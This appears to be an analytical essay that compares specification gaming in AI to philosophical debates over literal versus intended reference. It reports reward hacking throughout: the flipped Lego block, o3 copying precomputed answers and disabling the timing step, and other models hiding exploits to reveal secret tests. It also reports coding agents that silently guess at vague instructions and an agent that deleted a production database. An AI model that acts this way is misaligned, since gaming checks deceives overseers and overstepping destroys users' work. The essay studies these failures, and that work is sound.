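# Specification gaming as a default to the literal content of a specification

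## Specification gaming, and what words refer to when the intended target cannot be found

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the outcome its author intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had by then collected around 60 examples, give this definition in *Specification gaming* (2020), a post on the website of the AI company DeepMind. A specification is any text or function that defines what a system has to achieve, such as a reward function (a formula that scores a system's behaviour while it learns), a set of tests that a program must pass, or an instruction in plain English. People game specifications too. For example, a student rewarded for good homework can copy someone else's answers and learn nothing.

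Philosophers of language have a related puzzle about what a speaker has talked about when they have one thing in mind but use words, or a gesture, that pick out another. Under one possible rule, the literal default, if nobody can recover the intended target, the words refer to whatever they conventionally pick out. A system that games its specification looks much like a listener who follows this rule. Two small cases bring out the details that determine whether the likeness holds up and whether anyone should want machines to behave that way.

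### The flipped block

The designers of a robotics experiment wanted a red Lego block stacked on a blue one. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues tell, the designers rewarded the agent (the learning system that controlled the arm) for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the agent was not touching the block. Stacking the red block would earn this reward because it would lift the bottom face well off the table. The agent instead flipped the red block over. This raised the bottom face, which now pointed upwards, so the agent collected the reward without stacking anything.

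The height of the bottom face was a proxy, a measurable quantity that the specification rewarded in place of the outcome its author wanted. The intended target was the stacked blocks. The literal content of the specification was whatever the reward function computed, and the flipped block satisfied it completely. The specification left out two conditions that are easy to overlook. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller version would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

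The original experiment was a little more complicated than the retelling. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm that had 7.5 seconds for each attempt. The arm learned nothing useful from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movement almost never produces a stack. So they added smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, giving 0.125 for reaching the first brick and 0.25 for grasping it, with 1.0 for stacking it. While designing these rewards, they saw the arm flip the brick and traced the behavior to one component, a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. In the published scheme, the arm earns the grasping reward when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, on the assumption that only a held brick can be that high. If the reward tracks a point on the underside,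 tipping the brick over raises that point without a grasp.

Nothing in the reward function marks the flip as a failure. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to know how well a learning algorithm maximises a given reward should count the flip as an ingenious success. It becomes a failure when someone wants stacked blocks. The researchers compare it with Move 37, which surprised human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game against Lee Sedol. They concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome unexpected solutions from unwelcome ones. In practice, the distinction depends on what the designer meant, which the specification may not contain.

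### The switched portrait

The philosopher David Kaplan's *Dthat*, read at Stanford in 1970 and published in 1978, describes the matching problem about reference. In its example, a picture of the logician Rudolf Carnap has hung on the wall behind Kaplan for years. Without turning round, Kaplan points to the spot and says that *that* is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has replaced the picture with one of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice president. The problem is whether Kaplan referred to the picture of Carnap or the picture of Agnew.

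He may have referred to the picture he intended, in which case his remark is about Carnap's portrait, wherever it is now, and is true. Kaplan attributes a similar view to Keith Donnellan, who, in Kaplan's rough summary, held that for most purposes the thing a speaker points out is simply the thing the speaker intends. This verdict fits intentionalism, the view that the speaker's intentions alone settle what "this" or "that" refers to, regardless of the gesture or the audience. *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives* defends one version.

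Or the speaker referred to the picture he pointed at. Kaplan himself holds that the speaker said of a picture of Agnew that it shows a great philosopher, which is false. Kaplan argues that a competent public observer has no other natural way to interpret the speaker's words and gesture.

Kaplan may instead have referred to nothing, which would make this a case of reference failure. According to *Parasitic intentions. A case against intentionalism* (2023), the philosopher Jeffrey King takes this view and holds that the remark is neither true nor false.

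The case is hard partly because Kaplan seems to have two intentions at once. Michaelson (2013), in *This and That*, observes that he means to talk about both his picture of Carnap and the picture hanging behind him, without realizing that they are different pictures. A theory on which intention alone determines reference then implies either that he referred to both pictures or that there is no fact about which one he referred to, and Michaelson finds neither answer attractive. Ordinary speakers have less trouble with such remarks, and *Parasitic intentions* cites experiments by Rostworowski, Kuś and Maćkiewicz (2022) in which people tended to call them false, though how much a survey can settle about meaning is a further question.

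Kaplan did not think his verdict made intentions irrelevant. He remarks that the prankster who switched the pictures would understand perfectly well what Kaplan had been trying to say. So a speaker can fail to say something and still convey it, if the listener is able to work out what the speaker meant.

### When an intention is recoverable

An intention is recoverable if a competent, attentive interpreter could work it out from the words and their context. King, in *The Metasemantics of Contextual Sensitivity*, makes this a condition on reference. On his account, a speaker's "that" or "she" refers to an object only if the speaker intends that object and a competent, attentive, reasonable hearer who knew the common ground (what the people in the conversation mutually take for granted) would know that the speaker intends it. The word can still refer if the actual hearer misses the intention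 because she is daydreaming.

Two of King's examples show that context is sometimes enough to identify who a pronoun refers to, and sometimes not. In the first, a friend's father has just died, and the two of them used to go to New York Giants games together. An advertisement for Giants tickets comes on television, the friend looks pained, and you say "I know you miss him." Any reasonable hearer who knows the background can tell that "him" refers to the father, even though he is not in the room and nobody has pointed at anything. In the second, King stands on a pier at an ocean festival with thousands of people in sight, waves vaguely to the north, and says that she looks like a strong swimmer. He has a particular woman in mind, but no hearer, however competent, could tell which one.

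The test is less definite than it sounds, because even an ideal hearer's interpretation can depend on where they are looking. Michaelson imagines a field of dogs chasing frisbees. The speaker gestures in their direction and says "That dog is excellent at catching frisbees," meaning Champ, who is the best of them. A hearer who has been watching nothing in particular will settle on Champ, but one absorbed in Rover, who is nearly as good, will settle on Rover. Neither has been careless, and the common ground may not include where a hearer was looking.

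An intention may therefore be recoverable by one observer but not another. A visitor to Kaplan's office who sees Agnew on the wall and hears praise for a philosopher can tell that something has gone wrong. But only someone who knows the office, such as the prankster, can tell whose portrait used to be there. In the Lego experiment, an engineer who read all the reward components, including the 1.0 for a finished stack, would see at once what the arm was for. The learning algorithm had only the joint angles and speeds, the brick positions, and a number for the reward. It is not obvious whether the engineer or the algorithm should count as the interpreter.

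*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction as King, for agents that take instructions in ordinary language. A query is underspecified when it and the available context together cannot single out the sequence of actions the user intended, so the same sentence can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another.

### One wrong thing, or several candidates

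Kaplan's gesture has one natural target, which is not the one he intended. Similarly, a flipped block exactly meets the condition for the height reward. The same mismatch can occur in speech without any pointing. In an example from *Parasitic intentions*, someone looking at a chess set confuses the king with the queen and says "This chess queen is tiny." The queen in that set is large and the king is tiny. The hearer understands "queen" as the queen, while the speaker is thinking about the king. In all these cases, the literal default gives a definite answer.

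Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete the old branch (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code), and the repository has five old branches. "The old branch" fits each equally well. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses instructions of this sort, with phrases such as "the old one" and "the stale config" that match several candidates. Deleting stale branches is one of the 69 families of tasks in its benchmark. Michaelson's dogs and King's swimmer are also cases of this kind.

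A rule to follow the literal content does not help a hearer choose among the five branches, because the literal content does not determine which one to take. Kaplan appeals to intention here. He observes that when he points at his son, he is also pointing at the boy's jacket, a button on the jacket, and the dog standing behind, and that his intention makes the remark about the boy. He allows intention to settle a vague gesture only within limits, and the case of Carnap's portrait falls well outside them. This account explains what the speaker said, but it gives no guidance to a hearer who cannot recover the intention.

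### What a system can do when its specification misses

Each verdict on the portrait corresponds to a way a system can behave. The comparison is only about behaviour and does not assume that a learning algorithm reads its reward function or forms any view of it.

| What the system does | Verdict on the portrait | Lego task | "Delete the old branch," with five old branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the literal content | He referred to the picture he pointed at | Flips the red block | Has no single branch to act on |
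| Acts on an inferred intention | He referred to the picture he intended | Stacks red on blue | Deletes the branch the user meant, if the context shows which |
| Reports failure and does not act on a reading of its own | He referred to nothing | Reports that it cannot tell whether height is what the designer wants | Asks which branch |
| Guesses silently | None | Does not arise, since the reward is exact | Deletes one of the five and reports that the job is done |

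The third row is explicit failure, and the case for it depends partly on the arguments for reference failure. The last row has no verdict because the verdicts are about what a speaker's words referred to, and a hearer guesses only after the words are spoken. A hearer can guess, and guess correctly, no matter which verdict is right.

A silent guess means acting on one plausible reading of an unclear specification without saying that it is a guess. If a user asks for a branch to be deleted and one of five is then gone, the result can look exactly like a successful inference. It was a guess if nothing in the context favoured that branch over the other four.

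Ji and colleagues found that agents often guessed when an instruction did not fully name its target. When the instruction named the target in full, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted ended with only the intended change. At the vaguest level, that fell to 8.6%, and 75.1% of such runs affected a wrong object. The logs show agents inferring a plausible object from what was nearby and acting on it without checking. Agents stopped to ask in between 1.7% and 44.5% of all runs, depending on the model and the software around it. The study covered only three models, two of them small, and ran them with confirmation switched off, so the rates may not carry over to stronger systems or to ordinary supervised use.

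These figures come from comparing the state of the machine before and after each run, so they do not distinguish an agent that stated its assumption before acting from one that gave no sign of doubt. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, sorts replies to unclear queries into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that guess silently, showing no recognition that anything was unclear. When the assumption is stated, as in "I took the old branch to be the one from March", the user can see what to correct if it is wrong.

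A designer has to choose among these behaviours early. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains that the usual methods of machine learning force designers to write down an objective that is only a simplified proxy for what they want, and that good proxies get harder to find as tasks get more complex. A designer can therefore expect the specification to fail to match the goal somewhere, without knowing where, and has to decide in advance what the system will do when that happens. Kaplan's mistake did him no harm, whichever picture he referred to. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which a coding agent was reportedly working on a task that its user meant for the staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for testing. The instruction did not enforce that limit, and the agent deleted the company's production database and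 its backups.

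## The case for reading specification gaming as a literal default

A designer who trains a system on an ordinary reward function has already chosen, usually without noticing, what will happen when the function fails to match their intention. Training pushes the system towards whatever the function scores highly, and the intention has no further influence unless somebody rewrites the function. A listener who followed the literal default would reach the same result, because they would also go by the public content when they couldn't recover the intention.

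### Matching the parts

The designer corresponds to the speaker, and the specification to the utterance. Popov and colleagues wanted a stack of bricks and wrote a reward function, much as Kaplan wanted to praise a portrait of Carnap and produced a sentence and a gesture. What the function computes corresponds to the conventional content of the words. Neither depends on what its author was thinking at the time. Anyone can run the code on a given arrangement of bricks and get the same number the arm would get. The behaviour that training produces corresponds to the verdict on what the speaker referred to. When the arm learns to flip the brick, its behaviour fits the reward function as written, just as Kaplan's verdict fits the words and gesture he produced.

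The comparison with gestures is weaker in one respect, because a gesture picks out an object while a reward function ranks outcomes. The literal content of a reward function is therefore the highest-ranked outcome, and learning algorithms often stop short of it. In the scheme that Popov and colleagues published, a grasp earns a quarter of what a finished stack earns. If those values were already in place when the grasping reward was faulty, a finished stack still earned the most under the full specification. The arm had found an easy partial reward. The simplified version that Krakovna and colleagues tell, in which only height earns a reward, is a better example of a literal default.

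The rule also applies only when the interpreter cannot recover the designer's intention. The learning algorithm cannot, because the same movements would have produced the same numbers if the designer had wanted an upside-down brick. The reading therefore holds only if the interpreter is the algorithm and not an engineer who reads the code.

### A value for every state

Mathematicians call a function total if it returns a value for every input of the right kind, and partial if some inputs have no value. Division is partial because dividing by zero has no result. An ordinary reward function is total. It returns a number for every state the system can reach, including states its author never thought about, and it cannot return "undefined".

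The learning procedure more or less forces this. An agent such as the robot arm adds up its rewards over an attempt,

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last, and it adjusts its behaviour to make G larger. If a single reward in the sum had no value, G would have none either, and the algorithm would have nothing to increase. Engineers therefore treat a missing value as a bug and put in a number, often zero. But a zero does not mean that nobody has decided what the state is worth. It means that the state is worth exactly as much as every other state that earns zero.

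In the simplified Lego task, suppose both blocks have height h and width w, the code measures the height of the centre of the red block's bottom face, and the studs are small enough to ignore.

| Position of the red block | Reward | Did the designers have it in mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 | Yes |
| On top of the blue block | h | Yes |
| Upside down on the table | h | Apparently not |
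| On its side on the table | w/2 | Apparently not |

The upside-down block earns as much reward as the stacked one and is far easier to reach, since it takes one block and no alignment. When the block is on its side, its bottom face is vertical and it is hardly clear in English what the height of that face is, but the code still returns w/2. The output doesn't show which values the designers chose and which the formula produced on its own.

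A set of tests, like a function, gives a result in every case. Any program that runs will pass or fail each test, including one that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. This makes the literal default automatic for functions and tests. It is much less automatic for instructions in prose, because something in the system may have to interpret a phrase like "the old branch".

A designer could add a special value for states the specification does not cover, but would then have to find a way to recognise those states and decide what the system should do when it reaches one.

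### Can hearers find out what speakers intend?

Totality explains why literal content prevails in these systems, but not whether it should. On that second question, defenders of this reading can draw on philosophers who think that public content also determines what people refer to when they talk to each other.

Christopher Gauker argues that a speaker's intention does not settle what the speaker's words refer to. Hearers mostly learn what a speaker has in mind by interpreting the words, so if they had to know the intention first, they could never begin. Since people do interpret each other reliably, Gauker concludes that whatever settles reference must be something hearers can ordinarily observe. *A Plea for Pragmatics*, which sets out the argument in order to rebut it, repeats his example. Harry is trying on a garish tie when Sally says that "that" would go nicely with his new jacket. She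 is thinking of a tie he tried on two ties earlier, but Harry can only take her to mean the one he is wearing, and Gauker holds that this is the tie she referred to.

Harry could at least ask Sally what she meant, which a learning algorithm cannot do. If an inaccessible intention cannot settle what Sally's remark is about, it seems even less able to settle what an algorithm should do.

However, Gauker replaces intention with something broader than a formula. In his theory, which *Parasitic intentions* summarises, the referent is the object that best meets several criteria of accessibility, including pointing, salience, earlier mention, relevance and charity (preferring interpretations on which the speaker is saying something sensible). A hearer who used those criteria and knew that the reward came from a project on stacking would probably reject the flipped block as the target. Gauker's argument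 therefore supports relying on public evidence over private intention, but it gives much less support to relying on one formula over all the other public evidence.

Intentionalists reply that Gauker confuses what makes an interpretation correct with what leads a hearer to it. *A Plea for Pragmatics* compares the hearer to a detective. The facts of the murder (the butler, in the kitchen, with the frying pan) make one solution correct, and the detective, who did not witness them, can work reliably from bloodstains and fingerprints. Hearers can similarly infer an intention from words, gestures and surroundings. According to the philosopher Kent Bach, this evidence tends to be good because speakers choose an expression that will let this audience, in these circumstances, identify what they are referring to. For Bach (1992), an intention to refer is part of an intention to communicate, which succeeds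 when the audience recognises it.

This reply is convincing for conversation but transfers badly to reward functions. Popov and colleagues chose rewards of 0.125 and 0.25 to help the arm learn, not so that it would recognise what they wanted. The link Bach describes between intention and evidence is therefore much weaker there than in an English instruction, whose author writes for a reader.

### Reference by rule

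Stojnic, Stone and Lepore (2013), in *Deixis (Even Without Pointing)*, argue that a speaker's intentions play no role in determining what a pronoun refers to. On their view, the context of a conversation includes a ranking of people and things by prominence. A pronoun automatically refers to the highest-ranked candidate that fits its grammar, which for "him" means a single male other than the speaker or hearer. Linguistic rules also control the ranking. Pointing at someone moves them up, and so can the connections between sentences. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the word "him" refers to Stanley if the speaker is describing two similar events, and to Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling. A hearer has to work out which connection holds, but the rules then determine who "him" refers to.

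Stojnic and colleagues draw much of their evidence from variants of Kaplan's portrait example. A speaker thinks that Ann is standing behind her, but Ann has left the room and Sue has taken her place. The speaker points backwards and says "She is smart." Stojnic and colleagues hold that she has said that Sue is smart, even if the audience saw the switch and knows that she meant Ann. The audience can correct the remark afterwards, but the speaker can say in her defence only that she didn't intend to say it.

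In a more extreme variant, the speaker's hand goes numb, and she accidentally points at Sue while trying to point at Ann. She never intended to refer to whoever was in that direction. They argue that she has still said something about Sue. The original Lego fault resembles this case more than the portrait case, because Popov and colleagues had used the wrong reference point on the brick and the reward still tracked it.

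A theory like this, in which context determines the referent and the speaker's thoughts play no part, comes very close to describing a reward function. But the rule for "she" is partial, meaning that it doesn't supply a referent in every context. When a speaker points at Bill and says "She is smart", Stojnic and colleagues don't conclude that the speaker has referred to Bill. They call the utterance infelicitous, meaning that it misfires, whereas a reward function would still have returned a number.

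The usual intentionalist answer is that the speaker had more than one intention. *Demonstratives* (Speaks 2014), a set of course notes, applies this answer to the portrait. Kaplan has Carnap's portrait in mind, but he also intends to refer to whichever picture he is pointing at, and the intention about pointing takes precedence. He therefore refers to Agnew's picture, and his intentions still determine the reference. The same answer works for Ann and Sue, but not for the numb hand, because that speaker has no intention about which direction her hand ends up pointing.

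Radulescu, in *Intentionalism and the Natural Interpretation of Discourses*, answers related arguments by Stojnic differently. He argues that in some of the cases the audience is reacting to something other than reference, and that in others the natural interpretation is wrong. The first claim is easy to believe of an audience that challenges the speaker about Sue, since they are plausibly complaining about careless speech. The second is harder to accept, because it means that competent speakers can misjudge what someone has said even when they know all the facts.

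### Intentions that borrow from public cues

If a speaker can have two conflicting intentions, intentionalists need a rule for which one determines what the speaker refers to. Speaks tries several rules and finds exceptions. The intention that goes with the gesture does not always determine the reference. Suppose a lecturer points towards a student who seems to be asleep and says "that student", intending to refer to the sleeping student over there. If the student is only pretending to sleep, the lecturer still refers to him, although he does not fit that intention. Another possible rule selects the intention whose object an ideal hearer would pick. Speaks objects that this would not help anyone learning to interpret "that", because the learner needs to know what rule the ideal hearer follows. Similarly, if a specification required a system to do whatever a perfect reader would take the specification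 to mean, the system would still need to know what rule that reader follows.

*Parasitic intentions* turns this difficulty into an argument against intentionalism. Many intentionalists hold that when a speaker's intentions conflict, the one the audience can recognize determines reference. The intention to refer to the picture behind the desk prevails over the intention to refer to Carnap's picture because the audience can identify the picture behind the desk from the gesture and the word "picture", which rules out the frame and the wall. The content of the prevailing intention is then roughly "the object that these cues pick out". But if the cues already pick out an object, they could settle reference without the intention. A theory that uses only the cues predicts the same referent in these cases and is simpler.

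In a 2017 chapter that the paper quotes, Bach replies to this too. He argues that cues like gestures matter only because the speaker is using them and the audience takes her to be using them. They are evidence of what she means but do not determine it. *Parasitic intentions* answers that theorists like Gauker can describe how cues lead to a referent without mentioning the speaker's actual intention, whereas Bach cannot say which intention counts without mentioning what the audience can identify. This is a fair point about the order of explanation, but the argument from simplicity works only if the cues are enough on their own. Charity makes that doubtful, because a charitable hearer has to consider what a reasonable speaker would intend. The paper responds that a hearer can work this out entirely from public evidence, and that the answer may differ from what the actual speaker intends, as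 it does with the portrait.

The argument fits reward functions rather well. The designers of the Lego task also had two intentions. They wanted stacked blocks and, because they believed the reward would lead to stacking, they wanted the arm to earn as much of it as possible. King has considered a view on which the last intention in such a chain, the one closest to the act of speaking, determines reference. For the designers, that is the intention about the reward, and its content is whatever the function computes, so it adds nothing to the formula. Even some forms of intentionalism would therefore support the literal verdict here.

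*Parasitic intentions* still gives intention a role, because a string of sounds means something only if somebody produces it intending to use the language. The phrase "even natural numbers" needs such a speaker, but the speaker's intention does not determine which numbers the phrase covers. Likewise, a reward function exists because somebody wanted a task done, but calculation determines its value at a given state.

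### What ordinary speakers say

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what a competent speaker would say about these cases. Rostworowski, Kuś and Maćkiewicz, whose experiments *Parasitic intentions* relies on, put the question to several hundred people. They wrote short stories in which a speaker has one thing in mind and something public indicates another. In one story, Olivia is watching a chocolate Labrador and a red Irish Setter run round the ring at a dog show. She wants to point to the Labrador but accidentally points to the Setter and says "This dog is chocolate." Participants could answer that her statement was true, that it was false, or that they could not say. The statement is true if her intention determines what she refers to, false if her gesture does, and neither if she has referred to nothing, as King's account implies.

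People might say "false" whenever a speaker makes a mistake, so the researchers also wrote reversed versions. In these, Olivia wrongly thinks that the Labrador is red, and she says "This dog is red" while accidentally pointing to the Setter. Her statement is false if her intention determines which dog she refers to, and true if her gesture does. This version also tests King's account, since someone who thinks the reference has failed might answer "false" but has little reason to answer "true".

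The researchers also varied the public cue. In some stories it was the gesture, and in others it was a description, as when Olivia mixes up the breeds and says "This Setter is chocolate" about the Labrador. In others it was only salience, with one dog playing in front of the speaker while she thinks about another she saw earlier. Parallel stories involved wedding cakes and chess pieces.

The first experiment used 371 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the analysis kept the 290 native speakers who passed the checks. Each participant read one story for each kind of cue, either all in the original version or all in the reversed one. The table gives the share of answers that followed the public cue against the intention, leaving out the "cannot say" answers, which were about 10% of the total.

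| Public cue | Original version (answered "false") | Reversed version (answered "true") |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 78.2% | 63.8% |
| Description | 95.2% | 56.0% |
| Salience | 32.1% | 38.8% |

Pointing outweighed intention in both versions. Description overwhelmingly outweighed intention in the original version, but its 56% in the reversed version did not differ significantly from an even split. Some of those who answered "false" there may have felt that the speaker had referred to nothing, although participants' confidence in their answers counts against this. With salience alone, most people followed the intention, but in follow-up tests these answers shifted with the order of the questions and the exact wording of the story.

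A second experiment, with 116 participants after exclusions, repeated the pointing and description stories. In the original versions, 61.7% answered "false" for pointing and 71.7% for description. In the reversed versions, 82.2% answered "true" for pointing and 72.5% for description. The researchers also asked what the speaker had wanted to talk about. Participants readily agreed that Olivia wanted to talk about the Labrador. They were not inclined to agree that she wanted to talk about whichever dog she pointed at, although this intention is supposed to take priority on the view Speaks describes. An intentionalist can answer that this intention guides people's judgments without their awareness, and the researchers accept that their data don't rule this out.

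These results support the literal verdict about what a speaker has said, at least when the public cue is strong. Participants knew from the stories exactly what the speaker meant, so ignorance of the intention cannot explain their answers. But they only had to judge what was said, not act on it. A baker who sees a customer point at the wrong cake and ask for "this one" can agree about which cake the customer pointed at and still hand over the one the customer meant. Designers can use judgments of truth to predict how users are likely to describe a failure, and perhaps whose words they will blame for it, but not to decide whether a system should act on those words. The results also don't support a uniform literal rule, because people went back to the speaker's intention when the competing cue was weak.

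### Literalism as a deliberate rule

A designer might deliberately adopt the literal default for cases in which the system cannot recover the purpose of its instructions. One attraction is that scoring becomes predictable, because two engineers who disagree about what the author wanted will still compute the same reward for the same state. This does not make the system's behaviour predictable. Popov and colleagues could have quickly computed the reward for a tipped brick, but they had no reason to until the arm tipped one.

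The specification is also public to everyone who has the code. They can check it before training starts without asking the author what it was supposed to do or trusting the author's memory. After a failure, an auditor can trace the reward to the component that produced it, as Popov and colleagues did. If a system acts on an inferred intention, the auditor also has to examine the inference, and may have nothing to compare it with except the author's later account, which the author may have improved with hindsight.

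The rule also makes designers responsible for the literal content of their specifications. Stojnic and colleagues describe something similar in conversation. A speaker who wants to talk about Ann has to work out whom "she" will refer to under the rules of the language, and using the word commits the speaker to that referent. If the word refers to Sue, the mistake is the speaker's. This gives speakers a reason to choose their words carefully, and a literal default would give designers the same reason to check their specifications.

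But a speaker can usually turn round and see whom she is pointing at, whereas the designer of a reward function cannot inspect every position that a brick and a jointed arm might get into. Making designers answer for errors that no reasonable check would have found is closer to strict liability than to blame. A company might accept that liability as part of building such systems, but it is harder to justify for someone who types an instruction into a commercial agent. That person wrote the text but did not choose the rule by which the agent interprets it, and may not know that there is one.

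## Objections that nothing is interpreted, or that the intention was known

The literal default is a rule for interpreting what somebody said, so it is doubtful whether it can describe training with a reward function. During training, the function returns a number and the learning procedure adjusts the system, which may never receive the formula itself. A person who types an instruction into an agent at least expects something to read it, but someone who writes a reward function doesn't need to expect this.

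### Does anything read a reward function?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward reinforces the actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations, and does not state a goal. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button presses strengthen the routines the robot was using at the time, such as spotting trash and grabbing it. They do not give the robot a description of tidiness or automatically make it want somebody to press the button. Turner thinks reward works this way in any algorithm that uses it to make local changes to a system, but he is less sure whether the choice of algorithm affects what the system ends up pursuing.

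The Lego arm presumably tipped a brick while trying out movements, the reward went up, and tipping became more likely. On this account, nothing had to interpret the reward function, and the arm never chose its literal reading over another.

A defender of the literal reading can reply that it describes the whole arrangement of designer, function, training procedure and behaviour, not what the system thinks. A vending machine is literal in the same sense. It delivers the drink whose button the customer pressed, even if she meant to press another, and we can call it literal without supposing that it interpreted her.

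*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between a success metric, which measures how well a system is doing, and a target state, which the system steers towards. The reply requires only a success metric. Turner argues that the metric does not automatically become the system's target.

However, the reply gives up some predictive power. A listener who takes words literally will keep doing so in a new situation, but a trained system may not. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Its behaviour matched neither the literal content of the reward function nor the intention behind it. The literal reading therefore predicts behaviour reliably only in situations similar to those where training corrected the system.

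The reply also leaves us without an account of the system's reasons. Gauker's argument about Sally and the tie concerns a hearer who tries to work out what she means. A vending machine doesn't try to do this, so arguments about what a hearer should do when the attempt fails don't obviously apply to it.

Turner's argument may also apply less to more capable systems. In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select systems that do this. Against arguments of this kind, Turner argues in the essay that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching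 red objects as much as it favours seeking reward.

Much depends on how often the reward favors something other than doing the task. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden considers a system trained on human feedback that can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the human will rate highly. Seeking the rating then has a steady advantage over doing the task, and a system trained this way would come much closer to reading its reward function.

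### A default that never checks its condition

The literal default applies only when the interpreter cannot recover the intention, so it fits the Lego case only if the interpreter is the learning algorithm and not an engineer. But if Popov and colleagues had put a comment at the top of their code explaining in plain English that they wanted one brick on top of the other, the intention would have been about as easy to recover as an intention can be. The arm would still have learned the same movements, because the comment has no effect on the reward. Training of this kind follows the literal content whether or not the intention can be recovered, so its literalism is not a default.

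A system that could read the comment might still ignore it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make people smile, and which achieves it by paralysing their faces into permanent smiles. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. One objection is that such an intelligent system would know that nobody meant this. Bostrom accepts that it might, but its goal is the one the programmers wrote down, not to do what they meant. It would use its knowledge of what they meant only where that helped it achieve the written goal.

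*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites Bostrom for the worry that the gap between a literal specification and the intended outcome could become extreme if powerful systems operated in high-stakes settings. The smiling example is also a literal override, in which a system follows the literal content even though the intended target is known or recoverable. A better description of the intention would correct a literal default but might not correct a literal override.

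### What o3 said about its own plan

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes behaviour that looks like a literal override. METR, an organisation that tests what new AI models can do, uses "reward hacking" for any way that models cheat on tasks, so the term means roughly the same as specification gaming.

In one task, o3, a model from OpenAI, had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring code timed the kernel and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's program found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to measure the real running time. The output was correct and seemed to take almost no time. When METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

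METR contrasts this with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course. Hadshar recounts that the agent learned to go in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, instead of racing to the finish. The agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

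An answer given afterwards does not show that o3 considered the intention while planning. But METR also tried stating the intention in advance. It added one of four instructions to the prompt for a task called Optimize LLM Foundry and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to game the task, with 20 runs for each version. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

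| Added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to game the task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Researchers will use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each row has only 20 runs, so the differences could easily be due to chance, and the 95% rate is not good evidence that the request backfired. But if o3 had been gaming the task because it was unsure what the user wanted, the added instructions should have lowered the rate substantially.

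Other explanations are possible. METR says that models might see such tasks as a game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge, and that the research scenario was contrived in a way that o3 could probably notice. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions did match the user's intentions.

The behaviour was also far from universal. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, although METR may have missed some cases. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try.

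The human experts who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. METR adds that the experts had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which compared five models in four scenarios, found that o3 gamed its tasks by far the most, often after being told not to.

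Newer models have continued to do this. Rogero cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. In June, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether more capable models generally do this more often.

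A high rate of cheating does not by itself show that a model understood the intention. Rogero's finding that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to them in their reasoning is more relevant. But Rogero also quotes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that does so may know exactly what the user wanted, or it may be mistaken about which methods the user would accept.

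### Loopholes

People also do what someone said while knowing that the person meant something else. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) describes a mother who tells her daughter that she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The daughter piles all her toys on the bed.

To exploit a loophole like this, a person has to understand what the speaker wants, what she herself wants, and how the two conflict. She can then look for another possible reading of the request that suits her better. Unlike a listener who follows the literal default, she has already worked out the speaker's intention. A later paper from the same group, *Loopholes*, gives an example from the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a crowd of marching mill workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses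 as a barrier and kept still while the marchers ducked under them.

Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so before, typically starting at five or six and most often at seven or eight. Children get better at reasoning about what other people believe and mean at roughly these ages. Some parents reported loopholes at age two, but the researchers think these were more likely honest misunderstandings.

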